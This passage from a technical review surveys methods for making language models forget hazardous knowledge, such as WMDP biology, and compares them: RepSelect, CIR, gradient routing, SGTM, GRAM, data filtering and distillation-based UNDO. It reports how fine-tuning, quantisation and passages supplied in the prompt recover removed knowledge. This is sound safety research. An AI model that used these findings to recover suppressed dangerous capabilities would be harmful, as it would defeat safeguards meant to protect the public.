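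The method adds up the weight changes for the whole forget set without applying them, then finds the 512 strongest directions in the total. CIR deletes such directions entirely, whereas RepSelect shrinks each in proportion to its strength:

*new component = old component × (weakest strength among the 512 / this direction's strength)*

If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, RepSelect keeps a tenth of the component along it. It does this on both the activation and gradient sides, then changes the weights once. For behaviours that a model normally hides, it first trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, computes the update with the adapter in place, and then discards the adapter.

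Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five methods on three models of 8 to 16 billion parameters and five forget sets, two of which covered behaviours (sycophancy and advice on harming animals). They stopped each method once the model's next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. They then fine-tuned the models on related examples and measured the probability of the right or harmful answer, averaged per token. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability more than the best rival did, by a factor of 4 to 40.

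For biology on Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities in per cent were:

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Fine-tuning on general biology text or on Wikipedia recovered almost none of the knowledge that RepSelect had removed, and neither of two attacks tailored to its mechanism worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. MMLU fell by only 0.2 points.

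The factor of 4 to 40 should be read with caution, because the strict limit left the rival methods almost no room to unlearn anything. To address this, Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit by up to thirtyfold, but the rival methods still stayed above 11 per cent after fine-tuning.

The 3.8 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because there is no comparison model that never learned these facts. Such a model would still give a plausible answer some probability, so a very low value could mean that the model after unlearning avoids the answer rather than lacks the fact. When the model wrote freely, RepSelect reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 28.3 to 16.9 per cent, which is much smaller than the fall in probability.

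Behaviour improved modestly. For harm to animals, the probability per token fell by about 13 per cent. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1 per cent of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and the model can give equally harmful advice in many others.

Putting worked examples in the prompt did almost nothing to reverse RepSelect's unlearning. Five examples raised NPO's score on biology questions from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, while RepSelect's stayed at 0.001. However, each method was tuned separately for this test, so the figures don't show that a single model withstands both prompting and fine-tuning.

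### Telling the explanations apart

The four accounts agree that a separate change to each fact would last longer than a change to something the facts share. They disagree about the importance of damage, distance and direction, and some of the experiments provide evidence on this.

Damage to general abilities looks more like a sign that an update has touched something shared than the reason unlearning can be reversed. In the outside test by Xiao and colleagues, MLP breaking with CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.1 per cent, but retraining still brought back 45 per cent of the lost accuracy. Some of that may be a rebound, because the unlearned score of 20.2 was below chance. Forgetting can also be hard to undo even when the damage is large. When Sondej and colleagues loosened RepSelect's limit, MMLU fell from 71 to 49 per cent, and the answer probability after fine-tuning fell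 to 0.5 per cent. So the 0.1 per cent threshold doesn't hold in general, even in later work by the people who proposed it.

How far the weights move doesn't explain the reversals well either. Longer runs of RepSelect, which would usually move the weights further, forgot more at first but resisted relearning less. The direction of the update made a clear difference. When Sondej and colleagues confined the update to one band of components at a time, the low-variance bands gave deeper forgetting that fine-tuning reversed less. On one model's behaviour test, the high-variance bands seemed better before the attack but lost their advantage after it. This experiment is the most direct evidence for the account of Xiao and colleagues, because it changes only which components the update can use.

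It is less clear why the dominant directions are so easy to restore. If the reason is that harmless text also uses them, avoiding the directions that dominate the retain set should work better than avoiding those that dominate the forget set. The opposite should hold if the reason is only that the forget set varies most along them. In RepSelect's later tests, which shrink strong directions more sharply, using the retain set worked better for facts about real people and for both behaviours. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the answer probability for facts about people after fine-tuning was 23.8 per cent with the retain set and 37.5 per cent with the forget set. On WMDP the two differed by less than a point. Overlap with harmless text therefore seems to matter, at least outside WMDP. In the same tests, cleaning only the gradient side with directions from the retain set barely helped, which may be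 why MCU needs CIR.

The measurements also suggest a link with the inhibitor hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten largest components account for 19.3 per cent of the variation on the biology forget set and 4.5 per cent on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the ratio is 1.4. By this measure the top components are more specific to the forget set than the lower ones, although Sondej and colleagues conclude that the top components are not specific to it. The top components correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", so they seem to encode the topic and little about any single fact. An unlearning method that writes along them would in effect build a shared inhibitor for the whole topic, and fine-tuning on any text about the topic would act on that inhibitor.

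If this is right, Layered Unlearning and RepSelect solve the same problem in different ways, so combining them should work little better than using either alone. If layering still helped when updates already avoided the dominant directions, the inhibitors would have to be something else.

### Who has tested these methods

The most useful outside test was of CIR, with a positive result that fell well short of its developers' claims. Che and colleagues independently tested TAR. Sondej and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that prepares for relearning by calculating each unlearning update from weights nudged one step towards it. Combined with NPO, it left the answer probability at 15.6 per cent after fine-tuning, slightly worse than NPO alone. The results above for Layered Unlearning, MUDMAN, MCU and RepSelect come from their developers.

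Those developers also chose the attacks. RepSelect was tuned to minimise the same post-fine-tuning score that its main results report, and those results average the ten best of 30 attempts. Sondej and colleagues tuned and scored the rival methods the same way, and RepSelect kept most of its lead when they used the median attempt instead. But these results don't show how RepSelect would fare against an attacker with a larger budget and other data. Its biology forget set covered 189 questions, and a person trying to recover dangerous knowledge could draw on everything else the model had learned about the subject.

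## Does it help to fix where knowledge is stored during training, or to train a fresh copy?

The unlearning methods described so far all start with a finished model, whose developer did not control where training stored the knowledge. A developer who controls the training can avoid searching for the knowledge by leaving the dangerous text out, or by confining what the model learns from it to weights that she later deletes. If the model already exists, she can suppress the knowledge and then train a new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs.

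### Leaving the text out

Other approaches are usually compared with data filtering, because a model cannot store facts it never saw. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to list key terms from WMDP's biology texts. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last phase to a small classifier, which restored almost half of them. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one.

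O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology texts for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training. When they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text instead, circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

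Many WMDP questions can be guessed. In biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. For a second test, they hid the choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. Their unfiltered model was only modestly capable, because they stopped training it once it reached 50 per cent on the full benchmark.

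The practical difficulty is labelling the training text accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56 per cent of what it flags is harmless, so a developer has to throw away useful text or let some dangerous text through.

### Gradient routing

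In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that lets chosen texts change only chosen weights. The model still processes each text as usual, but during the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, a mask blocks or scales down the signal to some parts of the network. LACUNA used similar masking to plant facts in known places. In gradient routing, the developer uses it so that she knows what to delete.

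Cloud and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, or even make it negative, so that mostly the extra neurons learn.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

A 2024 experiment tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled and the rest were treated as harmless, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget-set stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When all the forget-set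 stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after correcting for the general damage. Its advantage is therefore in handling missing labels.

### Why unlabelled examples follow the labelled ones

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation *absorption*. The labelled examples build useful features in the removable weights. Those weights are also active when the model processes an unlabelled text on the same topic, so the model already predicts that text fairly well. Training changes weights in response to errors, so with few errors left, the rest of the network learns little from the text.

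Suppose the model's support for a right answer is *f* + *r*, where *f* comes from the removable weights and *r* from all the others, and the ideal total is 1. Labelled examples can change only *f*, and they raise it to 0.9. This leaves an error of 0.1 on unlabelled examples. Training on those examples splits the correction equally between the two parts, so *r* rises to 0.05, which is the support that remains after the removable weights are deleted. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, the error on the unlabelled ones would have started at 1, and training on them could have raised *r* to 1. In real training the two kinds of example are mixed, so *r* would rise more early on.

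In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that number. DEMix, a rival design that gives each topic its own MLP and switches the others off, failed whenever labels were missing. This fits the explanation, because the forget-set module was inactive on unlabelled stories and could not absorb anything from them.

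A larger test in the same paper is less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the neurons had evidently held much more than virology. After a short repair and retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. Biology did recover less than general text, but retraining on only two texts is a very weak attack.

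### SGTM

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves part of every layer for the unwanted topic and sorts the training texts into three groups. For biology, the rules are:

| Text | While the model reads it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The reserved weights are zero | Only the others |
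| Everything else | All weights are active | All |

The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. Cloud and colleagues blocked the training signal at the activations, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers. SGTM computes all the updates normally, then discards the unwanted ones. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, SGTM did less damage and let less forget-set information into the other weights.

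To measure how much knowledge remains after deletion, they trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its *leakage* was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.7 per cent, whereas a filtered model's leakage is 100 per cent by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the smallest had only 8 million parameters.

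They also compared how strongly text in each language would change each part of the network with no masks in place. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, so update size does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

### Relearning biology after SGTM and after RMU

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier put 3.7 per cent of the tokens under biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They added no artificial errors to the labels, which were already noisy because an article under medicine or chemistry can contain plenty of biology.

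For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). They also applied RMU to a model trained on the unfiltered data. They then fine-tuned all four models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

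The last two columns of the table express losses as compute. A value of 5 per cent means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5 per cent less compute.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used | Cost on medicine, chemistry and environment | Cost on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | | |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
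| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

The biology articles total about 137 million tokens, so relearning took text equal to two-thirds of that amount after SGTM and a tenth after RMU. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the saved compute went to training on more general articles. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another.

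To check that this general damage was not what slowed the relearning, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the two filtered models, from steps 8,500 and 8,000 of 9,689, whose general loss was about as high as SGTM's. SGTM needed about as many steps to relearn as the undertrained weak-filter model, and resisted relearning better than the strict-filter one for roughly the first 100 steps. If general damage were the whole explanation, the undertrained filtered models should have taken clearly longer to relearn than SGTM.

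In the same check, however, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, before the two curves met, so part of the knowledge had probably been removed only superficially. The loss had risen across biology tokens generally, so the higher average was not just the result of a few tokens with enormous losses.

All of this concerns how well small models predict text. They were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

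### Larger models with removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP to each layer for every sensitive topic. During training, text on a topic always updates that topic's MLPs but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. After a single training run, the provider can switch topics on for some users and off for others. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each combination of topics, which took five times as much compute in their example of five versions.

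In models of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM removed each topic about as well as filtering did. When only some of the data was labeled, GRAM did far better than filtering. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods had a larger effect on the removed topic, while general ability stayed close to normal. This is the best evidence so far that the approach keeps working in larger models. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per topic, and Roland and colleagues expect more training to recover part of the knowledge, as it would in filtered models.

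### Training a fresh copy

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used it to show how little a model's outputs reveal about what it has stored. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model itself and a model with random initial weights, to match the oracle on both languages.

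Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that began as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student took about as long as the oracle. So even an unlearning method that produced perfect outputs could leave the knowledge in the weights.

A student with random weights starts with no hidden knowledge and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that never affects those outputs cannot reach it. Suppose one teacher was never trained on Korean, and another retains the ability but never shows it in its outputs. If both give the same probabilities on every training text, then students with the same starting weights and the same data will end up identical.

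Suppression is imperfect in practice, so some knowledge could still pass to the fresh network. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in one model, and multiplication and division in another, using GradDiff, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. They then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh network. These students relearned the suppressed knowledge much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. RMU produced the weakest teacher in arithmetic. That teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62 per cent of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3 and 80 per cent for the teacher produced by the uncertainty method.

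### Damaging the weights instead of starting again

Training a student from scratch is expensive. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), the cheaper version, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

*starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise*

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work. Distillation then repairs the damage, usually until the student regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set.

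They place each model on a scale between plain unlearning and filtering:

*robustness = (UNDO score − unlearned score) / (filtered score − unlearned score)*

All three are scores on the forgotten skill after relearning. If the unlearned model scores 80 per cent, the filtered one 20 and the UNDO model 35, the robustness is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75. A larger α gave more robustness but needed more distillation. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 already helped. For arithmetic, the benefit was small until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

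The evidence for UNDO is weaker on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with α at 0.25 and no noise, which multiplies the weights by 0.75. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. They suspect they distilled too little, since the text they used amounted to 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but no one has shown that the full-scale version would work on such a model.

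### How long is long enough?

The token counts from these studies can't be compared directly. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) removed the fifth of a web corpus that was most medical and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of biology. The difference is probably partly because a model trained on web pages can quickly pick up the style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fastest fine-tuning settings for each model.

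Filtering's lead over RMU varies just as much. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover after document filtering as after RMU. After filtering that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, it needed 13 times as many as after RMU. Filtering's lead grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi's method adds active suppression to filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. For the largest model, this raised the number of tokens needed from 100,000 to 2.09 million, while adding RMU after filtering raised it only to 150,000. The model became slightly worse on general text and somewhat worse at biology. After a longer attack, it scored about as well on medical questions as a model trained with token filtering.

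### What each approach requires

| Approach | Labels | Main extra cost | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The whole corpus, before training | Harmless text lost to the filter | No |
| SGTM | Part of the unwanted text, before training | About 5% of compute | No |
| Distillation into a fresh network | A small forget set | A new training run | Yes |
| UNDO, strongest setting | A small forget set | 60–80% of the compute for retraining | Yes |

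*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested whether SGTM's masking could be added to a finished model with extra removable modules. After the modules were removed, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on WMDP. The masks kept new knowledge out of the original weights but did not remove what was already there. Distillation works on a finished model, but it requires enough text and computing power to rebuild the model's general abilities, which most people who download a model don't have.

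Filtering also can't prevent a model from working out dangerous facts from general science. Cloud and colleagues note that biology contains much of what a weapon-maker needs, so a filter broad enough to stop this could make the model useless for biology.

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on them. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM. This can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. To protect models that anyone can download, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to the filtered models, which made them much worse at using the passages. But none of their defences, alone or combined,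 withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together.
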